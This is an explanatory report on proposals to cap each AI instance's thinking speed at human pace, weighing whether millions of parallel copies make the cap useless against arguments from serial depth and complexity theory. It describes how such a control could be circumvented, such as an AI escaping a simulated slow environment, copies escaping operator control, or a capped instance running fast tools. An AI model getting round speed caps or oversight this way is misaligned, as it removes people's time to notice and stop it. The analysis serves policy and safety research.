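# Parallel AI Instances and Caps on Thinking Speed

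## What a thinking-speed cap limits and what it leaves free

A thinking-speed cap is a proposal to keep advanced AI manageable by preventing any single running copy of a model from thinking faster than a person. It does not limit the number of copies, so operators can run thousands or millions of them and let them exchange results. It is therefore unclear how much the cap would achieve. Some people think the copies make it nearly useless, while others think it still limits AI because some steps in a hard task have to wait for earlier ones. One rival proposal would instead limit the total computation spent on running AI, and another would limit what the copies may send each other.

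### Instances, tokens and batching

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own context (the text it has read and written so far) and its own output. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, the hardware makes one pass through all the model's layers to predict what comes next. The new token is added to the context and used in the next pass, so an instance can't start on a token until it has produced the one before. An instance's serial speed is the number of these dependent steps it takes per second.

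*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay about the chips of early 2024, estimates how long a pass takes. A large model had on the order of 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that must run in sequence. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a multiplication that makes good use of the hardware takes about 100 microseconds. Running 200 in sequence takes 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens per second.

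However, one pass can serve many instances. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory on every pass, but it can then apply them to a hundred contexts in little more time than it needs for one. Operators routinely group requests this way, which is called batching. If 100 instances share a 20-millisecond pass, each is still limited to 50 sequential tokens per second, but the hardware produces 5,000 tokens per second in total.

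An operator can to some extent trade speed per instance for number of instances. Hardware that produces 6 million tokens per second could in principle run 100,000 instances at 60 tokens per second, or a million instances at 6. Memory limits this trade, because every instance needs room for its own context. But a cap on the speed of each instance does not by itself reduce total output.

### Proposals to slow AI to human timescales

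The idea of holding AI to a human pace is older than today's language models. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) recommended limiting an artificial general intelligence to roughly the computing resources of a human brain, with hardware that performs no more operations per second than a brain does. This would keep it from becoming what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, a mind that does what human minds do but much faster. They considered the hardware limit insufficient alone, and their proposal assumes further limits in software to stop the system from thinking better than people, upgrading its own hardware or buying computing power online. The concern about buying computing power applies directly to a speed cap, since the extra hardware could run extra instances, each within the limit.

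In *Slowed ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Lester Leong proposes running a very capable model on a "slow substrate", a physical medium that nobody could speed up past a certain ceiling, such as DNA computers, enzyme reactions or oscillating chemical mixtures. Developers might train the model on ordinary chips first and transfer it afterwards. One commenter replied that it would be easier to slow down ordinary computers. Leong agreed that this should work in theory and would make a good test, but cautioned that a more efficient design might one day let even old hardware outpace human thought, and that a slow environment simulated on a fast machine would be easier for the AI to escape.

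Leong treats total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and number of agents. He would raise the quality and lower the speed and the number of agents by the same proportion or more. His example is a plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity, which took Einstein about ten. He concentrates on speed because earlier work, Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, had already explored the number of agents. It uses multiple aligned agents to align a single smarter one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had questioned whether quality and alignment can be separated so cleanly in such a scheme.

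A speed cap is milder than Leong's proposal because it allows agents to think at human speed, rather than much slower, and doesn't limit how many agents there are. Under Leong's formula, cutting speed tenfold while running ten times as many copies would leave total intelligence unchanged.

Supporters of a cap want it to limit capability, so that an AI cannot fit years of human-equivalent thought into an afternoon. They also want it to give people time to notice and stop a dangerous course of action.

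Both aims concern everything the AI system does, but the cap applies to each instance separately. This difference matters most for oversight, which depends on how fast the supervisor is relative to all the activity it supervises. In later comments, Leong relies on this ratio when he proposes that a weaker but far faster AI inspect a superintelligence's output one bit at a time and approve or veto each bit before release. Because each bit has two possible values, looking 60 bits ahead takes about 10^18 operations, which he thinks is feasible at the speed ratios he has in mind. Ideally, every channel from the superintelligence to the outside world would pass through the inspected interface. If a thousand slow instances each had their own outlet, the same supervisor would have a thousand times as much to inspect.

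### Human speed in tokens

A cap on thinking speed needs a specific number, and human reading speed provides a convenient one. In *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who has led teams at Google and Baidu, puts reading speed at about 250 words per minute. At 0.75 words per token, that is 5.6 tokens per second, which Ng rounds to 6. Reading is a generous standard, since a fast typist produces only about one word per second. Silent thought has no agreed rate in tokens, so 6 tokens per second is best treated as a round figure for working examples.

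Commercial models run well above it. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Anthropic's model of that name, released in September 2026, at 55 to 69 output tokens per second, depending on the effort level the user sets. Its page *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* lists 71 for OpenAI's flagship of that month. These ordinary serving speeds are roughly 9 to 12 times human speed.

Customers can pay for much higher speeds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 runs at 52.8 tokens per second and has a fast mode at about 2.5 times its standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service for selected customers that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard rate and 125 times human speed. In May, VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reported 981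 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on specialized chips from Cerebras, 23 times the median speed among providers. Serial speed thus depends heavily on how an operator serves a model, so anyone enforcing a cap would have to check the serving arrangement as well as the model.

A chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long takes more than four and a half hours at 6 tokens per second and a little over two minutes at 750. Ng argues for the higher speed on commercial grounds. When a model plans, uses tools and revises its own drafts, it may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before a person sees any output, so slow generation becomes the bottleneck. A cap at human speed would deliberately impose that bottleneck.

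Output tokens are an imperfect measure of dependent steps. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as the fastest system, at 939 tokens per second, with the runner-up at 436. Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which drafts many tokens together and refines them over several rounds, so its 939 tokens do not represent 939 dependent steps. The amount of computation per token also varies, because a pass through a large model uses more computation than a pass through a small one.

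A cap in operations per second, the unit Trazzi and Yampolskiy chose, would work less well. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computation), and that one pass through a leading model of early 2024 takes 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP. On those figures, a computer limited to the brain's rate of arithmetic could still produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. That is enough to run one instance at well over a hundred times human speed, or well over a hundred instances at human speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also cite an estimate of at most 10^17 operations per second for the brain, and a cap set at that figure would allow a hundred times as many tokens.

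### Total work and serial depth

How much a speed cap delays a task depends on how much the task's steps rely on one another. Total work, W, is the number of steps the task needs across all instances. Serial depth, D, is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If each token counts as one step, writing 100 unrelated product descriptions of 500 tokens each takes 50,000 steps of work but has a depth of only 500. A single 50,000-token argument where each line builds on the last has the same total work but a depth of 50,000.

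Suppose that N instances share a task and that each runs at speed s. Together they take at most N·s steps per second, so the task lasts at least W/(N·s) seconds. The longest chain moves forward at speed s however many instances stand by, so the task also lasts at least D/s seconds. With a sensible division of labor, the wall-clock time T (the time that people outside the system would measure) satisfies

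max( W/(N·s), D/s ) ≤ T ≤ W/(N·s) + D/s

The upper bound comes from a theorem that the mathematician Richard Brent published in 1974. The steps can be sorted into D levels, so that each step depends only on steps in earlier levels. If a level contains w steps, N instances finish it in w/N rounds, rounded up, which is less than w/N + 1. Adding up the D levels gives fewer than W/N + D rounds, and each round lasts 1/s seconds.

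Suppose a task has W = 1,000,000 and D = 10,000, and every instance is capped at 6 tokens per second, with one token counted as one step.

| Instances | Time if work were all that mattered, W/(N·s) | Time for the longest chain, D/s | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3 hours | 27.8 minutes | 46.3 hours |
| 100 | 27.8 minutes | 27.8 minutes | 27.8 to 55.6 minutes |
| 10,000 | 17 seconds | 27.8 minutes | 27.8 to 28.1 minutes |

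The first 100 instances cut the time from nearly two days to less than an hour. Increasing their number to 10,000 saves at most half of the remaining time and leaves the average instance idle about 99 percent of the time. No number of instances can bring the task below 27.8 minutes, so the greatest possible speedup from adding them is W/D, here a factor of 100. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967, that the part of a job that must run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors.

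A single instance at 750 tokens per second would finish the whole task in about 22 minutes, sooner than any number of instances running at human speed. This happens whenever the fast instance's speed advantage exceeds W/D. The example also shows where Leong's formula goes wrong as a guide to speed caps. Speed and number of agents are interchangeable in the term W/(N·s), but D/s depends on speed alone, so adding instances cannot make up for lower speed.

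The bounds assume that communication between instances is instant and uses no tokens, and that somebody knows in advance which steps the task needs and which instance should take them. Real instances use tokens to read one another's output and sometimes repeat or undo work. The two lower limits still hold despite these complications, but the upper bound is optimistic.

Depth also depends on the method, and a task may allow several. Adding 1,024 numbers by keeping a running total takes 1,023 additions, each dependent on the last. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes the same 1,023 additions but only 10 rounds. A speed cap that severely slows the running total hardly affects the pairwise method if there are enough instances. For a task such as proving a theorem or designing a chip, nobody knows beforehand how short the shortest workable chain of dependent steps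 is. Some methods may shorten the chain but require far more total work, which becomes more practical when copies are cheap to run.

### Four kinds of limit

A speed cap limits the serial speed of each instance but not the number of instances. A depth cap limits how many sequential steps one instance may take before its operator stops or resets it. A compute cap limits the total rate of computation spent on running AI, regardless of the number or speed of the instances. A communication limit restricts what instances may send each other, how often, or through which channels.

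A speed cap limits the thinking speed s but leaves the number of instances N free. For a given model, a compute cap roughly limits the product N·s, so an operator could still use the whole allowance on a few very fast instances and finish a long chain quickly. A depth cap leaves both s and N free. An instance that can pass its notes to a fresh successor can continue the same chain after a reset, so the effect of a depth cap depends on whether communication is also limited.

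In *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre distinguishes several such controls that chipmakers could build into AI hardware as security features. A speed limit would stop a model from running faster than a governing body allows. Metered use would require the operator to get fresh permission after a set amount of computation. An allow-list would fix which other chips each chip may connect to and so cap the size of a cluster. Aguirre also proposes a legal ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second on the computation behind a model's output.

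He notes that allow-lists could enforce the speed limit, so one piece of hardware might implement more than one kind of restriction. But an allow-list between chips isn't a limit on communication between instances. Batching lets many instances run on the same chips, and a rule about which chips may connect doesn't separate them.

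## The view that many copies make a speed cap nearly useless

A speed cap blocks only one of the ways an AI system could outperform people. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in the chapter *Forms of superintelligence* of *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence is a humanlike mind that runs much faster, which is what Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to prevent. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

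Bostrom illustrates the collective form with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's caliber appears once for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and new ideas arrive very quickly. Nobody there thinks faster than an ordinary person, so a cap at human speed would change nothing. Quality superintelligence can also comply with the cap, since by definition it only has to match human speed.

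Bostrom also argues that any one of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two, and could do so sooner than people could starting from today. He calls this equal indirect reach. He does not discuss speed caps, but his argument implies that a large population of capped copies could design a smarter model, or a way to run one faster on hardware that the cap does not cover. The cap would then only delay a speed superintelligence. Bostrom's argument doesn't settle how long the delay would last, and a delay of several years could still be worth having.

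The three forms differ more in what they can do directly. Other things being equal, Bostrom expects the speed form to do best on long series of steps that must happen in order, and the collective form to do best on tasks that divide into parts or need many perspectives. Some problems have so many interdependent parts that nobody can check a solution piece by piece. He thinks a loosely organized collective might be unable to solve these without first making itself more intelligent.

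*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, suggests that a comparable fast system can do anything a collective can, at least as well. A collective needs a task that can be divided, usually has more communication overhead, and can't finish any single piece as quickly. Someone thinking at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. This is a good reason to prefer speed when both are available. But under a cap operators can only add copies, and the cap could still be nearly useless if enough copies can do the work, even less efficiently than a faster system would.

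### How many copies could run

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model already has the hardware for a very large population. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the calculation in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. If training used C operations over t seconds, and one forward pass through the model uses f operations, the same chips can afterwards perform

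C / (t·f) forward passes per second

Davidson's toy example came to 40 million forward passes per second. Since a forward pass normally produces one token, that is enough to run about 6.7 million instances at 6 tokens per second each.

Model size largely cancels out of this calculation. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, because it also requires working backward through the model to calculate how to adjust its parameters. A cluster that trains on D tokens in t seconds can therefore perform roughly 3D/t forward passes per second. For example, a run of 100 trillion tokens over 87 days would give Davidson's figure. In practice the number would be lower, because chips can process many tokens of training text at once, whereas running instances write one token after another.

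Davidson assumed that the company would use all of its training chips to run copies, and that the model could do all the cognitive work of an AI company's researchers. He allowed that the first such model might need a thousand forward passes to match one second of human work. Even then, 40 million passes per second would equal the labor of 40,000 people. He put the number of people advancing the state of the art at AI companies in the hundreds. He expected later models to need only a few passes for the same work.

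This discount matters more under a speed cap than it did in Davidson's argument. If one second of human-quality work takes 1,000 tokens, an instance limited to 6 tokens per second needs almost three minutes to do it. Together, the instances would still do as much work as 40,000 people, but each one would be about 170 times slower than a person. A cap set at human reading speed could be much stricter than it sounds, at least for models that need to write at length before they reach a good answer.

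Later estimates also run into the millions. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's hardware could support about 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Denain, Ho and Sevilla call the calculation speculative. It covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

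The number of copies a company can run grows with its hardware. If a company quadrupled its computing capacity, while the share used to run models and the hardware needed per copy stayed the same, it could run four times as many copies. More efficient software also allows more copies without new chips. In Davidson's example, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the number of AI workers from 30 million to 300 million.

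AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. If a regulator limited each copy to human speed, the same hardware could in principle run 50 million copies, provided it had enough memory.

All of these figures describe capacity, which companies may use for something else. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the assumption that a company would train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of instances of it there. It predicts that most of the cloud providers' new computing power will serve customers, whose payments also have to fund research. This objection is about profit, so it would do little to reassure someone worried about a company or government that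 had decided to put research first, or about copies that had escaped their operator's control.

### Why copies might work together better than people

A million people do not accomplish a million times as much as one person, because they have to recruit, train, brief and persuade one another. People who expect a lot from copies argue that software avoids much of this work.

The clearest case is the time it takes to train researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A company could probably start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by postponing other computing jobs, or within weeks if it had to install new hardware. Each copy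 would start with everything the original had learned.

An instance can also fork into several copies in the middle of a task, give each copy a different part of the problem, and combine their results. Each copy starts with the full context of the work so far, including the dead ends and half-formed plans that a human manager would struggle to put into a briefing.

Afterwards the copies can share what they have learned. Bostrom describes a billion copies that periodically synchronize their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies with identical weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) can also pool the adjustments each would make to those weights, so that all of them gain what one has learned without having to read anything.

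A cap on output tokens doesn't slow down reading. A language model can take in several books in seconds because it processes many tokens of existing text at a time. A capped instance could absorb almost at once a log that would take a person hours to read, and then resume writing at human speed. To slow down teamwork, the cap would have to limit input as well.

Bostrom also expects copies to share a goal. He calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan", and such a group would avoid the conflicts of purpose that hamper human organizations. But he includes the common goal in his definition, and identical weights do not guarantee it. Today's instances take much of their purpose from their instructions, so two copies that represent opposite sides in a negotiation will have conflicting goals.

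Sharing also has limits. When copies specialize through further training, their weights diverge, so an adjustment that helps one may not suit another. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that records of what one agent did don't always contain the information another needs to learn how to act. Shared logs are therefore likely to work better for facts and intermediate results than for skills.

### The reply that copies think alike

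The sameness that makes copies easy to coordinate could also make most of them redundant. Given the same problem, they may choose the same approach, make the same mistake and find one another's reasoning convincing.

A standard result in statistics shows how severe this can be. Suppose that N copies estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

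N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent ones, and adding another million makes almost no difference.

The formula applies to copies that answer the same question. Copies that each read a different document or test a different component aren't doing redundant work just because they would all do it the same way. Operators can also vary the copies' instructions and sources, or train some of them as specialists. These measures help most when somebody already knows how to divide the problem, and least when everyone is stuck and needs an idea that the model is unlikely to have.

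Genewein and colleagues write that human groups gain from working in parallel and from the diversity that specialization brings. They observe that specialization in today's AI teams is often superficial, little more than a different prompt for the same general model, and that the gains often come from parallel work alone. They consider it an open research question whether a group of near-identical language models can become more than the sum of its members. A later section covers experiments on conformity among copies, which bear directly on this question.

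### Numbers and speed on the way to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* examines how AI might advance from artificial general intelligence to artificial superintelligence. It defines general intelligence as roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by its definition, should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

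The paper makes two arguments about copies, and a speed cap weakens only the first. The first describes millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and the paper says it is hard to deny that they would amount to superintelligence. That scenario relies on speed as well as numbers. The second argument doesn't require fast instances. It supposes that individual models stop improving at about human level while computing power continues to grow, so that companies could run perhaps millions of instances within a few years. If groups of them became superhuman through size alone, the result would be superintelligence even though no single instance was a genius.

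Genewein and colleagues present this view as a possibility. They say the main question is which tasks groups can handle, and they call for research into how group performance depends on whether a problem is parallel or sequential. Their definition involves doing ten years of expert work in one year. Under a cap at human speed, the copies would have to rearrange that work so that no chain of dependent steps took longer than a year.

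The authors estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold per year. After another decade of this growth, 10 billion copies could run for every instance that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if spending stopped growing, the authors expect the computing cost of a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold per year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They have in mind projects such as the one that produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

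Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, put even more weight on the number of agents. They think the familiar picture of a single enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and the next will come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They warn that the single-mind picture leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They do not mention limits on thinking speed, but the same criticism would apply to a cap designed to stop one very fast mind.

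Evans and colleagues' main experimental evidence is less helpful to the case against a cap. It comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They report that models such as DeepSeek-R1 improve through internal debates, in which different perspectives question and correct one another, and not simply by thinking longer. They also report that strengthening this pattern makes the models more accurate. Yet each debate takes place inside one instance, one token after another, so a speed cap would slow it down. Separate instances could prepare their opening arguments at the same time, but each rebuttal would still have to wait for the argument it answers.

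### What the view depends on

Copies make a speed cap nearly useless only if the work people fear divides well among them. The search for security flaws is a plausible example, since each instance can inspect different code and test whatever it finds. Strategy is a harder case, and Bostrom lists some kinds of strategic thinking among the problems that a collective might fail to solve. The cap's effect depends on how long the longest chain of steps takes compared with the time people need to respond. At 6 tokens per second, a chain of a million tokens takes less than two days, which would barely delay a project lasting months. A chain of 100 million takes more than six months. For research, the closest thing to an estimate of what is lost by dividing the work is the parallelization exponent, which measures how much progress extra researchers add.

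Coordination also has to take little time and computation. If a million instances each read a 500-token report from every other, they read 500 trillion tokens in a single round. A hierarchy in which each coordinator summarizes ten reports avoids this. Six layers are enough for a million instances, and at 6 tokens per second, writing the summaries takes a little over eight minutes. That delay is trivial, but the hierarchy works only if the important details survive six rounds of summary. Genewein and colleagues warn that larger groups need more orchestration, which could quickly bring diminishing returns.

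Finally, the view holds only if operators are free to keep adding copies. Chips, electricity and money already limit the number, but still allow for millions. A government that adopted a speed cap could limit the number further by law, since an agency able to measure the speed of every instance could probably count the instances too.

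## The view that a speed cap still binds because some steps must wait for others

Capped instances sharing a task, however many there are, cannot finish it sooner than one of them could work through the task's longest chain of dependent steps. Everyone accepts this limit, but people disagree about how long the chains are in the tasks they worry about, such as weapons research or planning against an opponent, and about whether a better method could shorten them.

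### What a faster mind gains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh is mainly time, because discoveries build on one another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before somebody discovered electricity. He calls this resource "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. A faster mind gets more of it per day. A larger population can explore each stage more thoroughly, but it can't begin the next stage until somebody has made the discovery it depends on.

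Yudkowsky gives the example of the chipmaker Intel, which had not tried to release new generations of chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. He infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others it had yet to make. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

Computers can run far longer sequences of steps than people can. A neuron fires at most about 100 times per second, so anything the brain does in one second must take about 100 sequential steps or fewer, even though billions of neurons take part. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could run about 10^14 sequential events in a day. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would contain only about 10^12 remarks. But the 100-step limit also supports the opposing view, because people recognize faces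 and follow speech within it, so processing with many parallel steps and few sequential ones can evidently achieve a lot.

Yudkowsky describes a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" on the internet to show how poorly numbers can substitute for one good mind. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and strong young players coordinated them. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which weakens the evidence considerably. He also notes that AIs could have copied chess skill from one member to all the others.

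Yudkowsky thinks an extra decade is worth much more to human science than extra scientists. One possible reason is that discoveries must be made in sequence, which would limit copies of an AI too. Another is that human institutions waste talent, for example when a field pays attention to only a few leaders. Yudkowsky finds the institutional explanation more plausible, though he admits that the sociology of science is not his field. If he is right, the record of human science supports a speed cap less than it first seems to.

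Yudkowsky also doubts that faster hardware will be key to an AI's growth. He expects better algorithms to matter more, partly because they can reduce the number of sequential steps in a thought. A speed cap limits tokens per second but not tokens per thought, so an instance that learns to reach the same conclusion in 100 tokens instead of 1,000 gets there ten times faster without breaking the cap. He also considers a deliberately slow AI on vast hardware, built to give people time to react. He suspects, though he says he is uncertain, that its overall growth might be no slower, because its developers would have given it more hardware than it would otherwise have had, and each improvement to its algorithms would then bring a larger gain.

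### Problems that resist parallel machines

Complexity theory, the study of how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, offers a more exact version of the argument. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines the class NC as the problems that a parallel machine can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning a fixed power of log n, using a polynomial number of processors. For an input of a million items, log n is about 20 in base two, so a method that takes (log n)² rounds would need about 400, while a step-by-step method might need a million. Summing a list by adding its numbers in pairs is a simple example of a polylogarithmic method.

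Every problem in NC is also in P, because a single computer can do all the processors' work in turn. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, meaning that they have no fast parallel solution. The most likely candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P has a fast parallel translation into it, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given network of logic gates on given inputs. Each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it, and a single chain may include almost all the gates in the circuit.

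A problem that looks sequential can still have a fast parallel method. Bipartite matching asks whether n men and n women can all pair off with willing partners, and textbook methods build up the pairing one improvement at a time. In the 1980s, researchers found fast parallel methods that used random choices. In June 2026, Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf removed the need for randomness, which put the problem in NC, the class of problems with fast deterministic parallel algorithms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes this in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* as resolving a central problem in parallel algorithms.

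The belief that P is larger than NC remains unproved, even after a year of AI-written proofs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results up to October 7, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, none of which separates the two classes. *Intrinsic Sequentiality in P* (2026) proves that one problem in P takes time proportional to its size, but only on machines that pass information one hop at a time over links of limited capacity, a restriction that is not part of the definition of NC.

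In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP. Their proofs show that computing a quantity called the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. This limits the total work but leaves open how much of it can happen at once. In this algebraic setting, long chains of dependent steps are often avoidable. Leslie Valiant and three colleagues showed in 1983 how to rearrange a small circuit of additions and multiplications into a shallow one of polynomial size, provided that the polynomial it computes has a modest degree.

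Experts can also be wrong about which problems are hard. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that much work on hard problems had relied on. He lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, then raised it to 96 after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. He now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. His colleague Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), instead advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave the relation between P and NC open.

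### A puzzle that a million machines cannot hurry

In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until somebody has done a set amount of sequential computation. The solver receives a large number m, the product of two secret primes, and a number of steps t. Starting from 2, the solver squares the current value, keeps the remainder after division by m, and repeats this t times:

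x₀ = 2, xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ² mod m

The final value, 2^(2^t) mod m, unlocks the message. With m = 3,233, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 256, 876, 1155, 2029, 1232, 1547. A second machine can't start on steps 11 to 20 early, because it needs the tenth value from the first machine. If a million machines each took an equal share of the steps, only one would be working at any moment. Extra circuits can speed up a single squaring, since long multiplication can be split into parts, but they can't start the next squaring early.

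The puzzle's maker has a shortcut. Since 3,233 = 61 × 53, the remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat every 60 × 52 = 3,120 powers. For t = 20, the maker divides 2^20 by 3,120, gets a remainder of 256, and needs only 2^256 mod 3,233, which takes 8 squarings instead of 20. With realistic numbers, the shortcut replaces trillions of squarings with a few thousand.

Rivest published a puzzle of nearly 80 trillion squarings in 1999 and expected it to last about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years. Another team, whose specialized hardware needed about two months for the same calculation, was close to finishing. That hardware did each squaring faster, which a speed cap would prevent if it applied to this kind of computation.

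However, a cap on a model's output would not limit how fast the squaring runs. An instance limited to 6 tokens per second can write a short squaring program and run it on an ordinary processor at full speed. Unless the cap also covers the model's tools, it slows only the steps that need the model's own judgment.

The puzzle's sequential barrier lasts only as long as nobody finds a way around it, and a million machines could try to do so by looking for the secret primes. Much of the work in the best publicly known factoring methods can be split among machines, but no published method is close to practical for a number as long as Rivest's. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, is virtually certain that AI companies hold important unpublished results that bear on cryptography, but he doesn't know exactly what they are.

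### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning. They call a problem parallel if it is in NC, meaning that circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve it, and inherently serial otherwise. They hypothesize that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They compare a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total computation. Extra processors help with the easy puzzles, whose blanks are independent, but not with the hard one, where each blank depends on others.

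The theory fits language models well because a single pass through a model has a fixed depth. A model with 96 layers takes 96 sequential steps per pass, whether it's reading one sentence or a whole book. Liu and colleagues calculate that such a model can process 32,768 tokens of existing text in 96 steps, but needs 3,145,728 steps to write the same number of tokens, because writing takes one pass per token. A capped instance that reads a long report almost instantly has therefore done a lot of computation in few sequential steps.

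Writing out intermediate reasoning removes the fixed limit on sequential steps, because a longer chain of thought means more passes in sequence. In theory, a standard fixed-depth model can solve only problems within a small part of NC in one pass, but it can solve any problem in P with a polynomial number of reasoning tokens. This is the best technical argument for measuring a speed cap in output tokens, because if each token has bounded depth, a limit on tokens per second also limits sequential computation per second.

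The limit depends on the model's design. Developers can add layers, or run the same layers repeatedly before the model produces a token. Liu and colleagues list repeated layers among the methods that add real depth. A regulator who counted only tokens would miss these steps. Even an ordinary 96-layer model performs 576 layer steps per second at 6 tokens per second, several times the firing rate in the 100-step rule, although a layer and a neuron firing are very different kinds of step.

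Diffusion models refine a draft over several rounds, and counting those rounds could overstate how much useful depth a model has. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model with a fixed-depth network and a fixed-size output can't solve inherently serial problems, even with unlimited rounds. Their proof assumes a well-trained model and may not hold if the output grows with the problem.

The paper's clearest example of a serial problem is Rule 110, a row of cells, each on or off. Eight simple rules determine a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. Predicting a cell's state many steps later is P-complete, so nobody expects a general shortcut. The paper makes a similar argument about colliding particles, because billiard balls can be arranged to imitate any computer. It also constructs decision problems in which even an approximately optimal strategy needs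 sequential computation.

Their case for mathematical questions is weaker. They observe that school word problems form networks of arithmetic steps, much like the circuit value problem, and conclude that such questions are likely to be serial. But special cases of a P-complete problem can be easy to solve in parallel. In the same 1974 paper that gave the scheduling bound, Brent showed how to evaluate an ordinary arithmetic expression in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with its length. They also cite benchmark scores that favor longer reasoning over majority votes, which this report covers later when it compares the two methods.

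### From worst cases to real tasks

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem. A parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough. They call for experiments that vary the ratio of sequential to parallel computation on real tasks. Nobody has derived a minimum chain length for developing a weapon or planning a campaign, so a regulator cannot use the theory to calculate the minimum number of days either would take under a cap.

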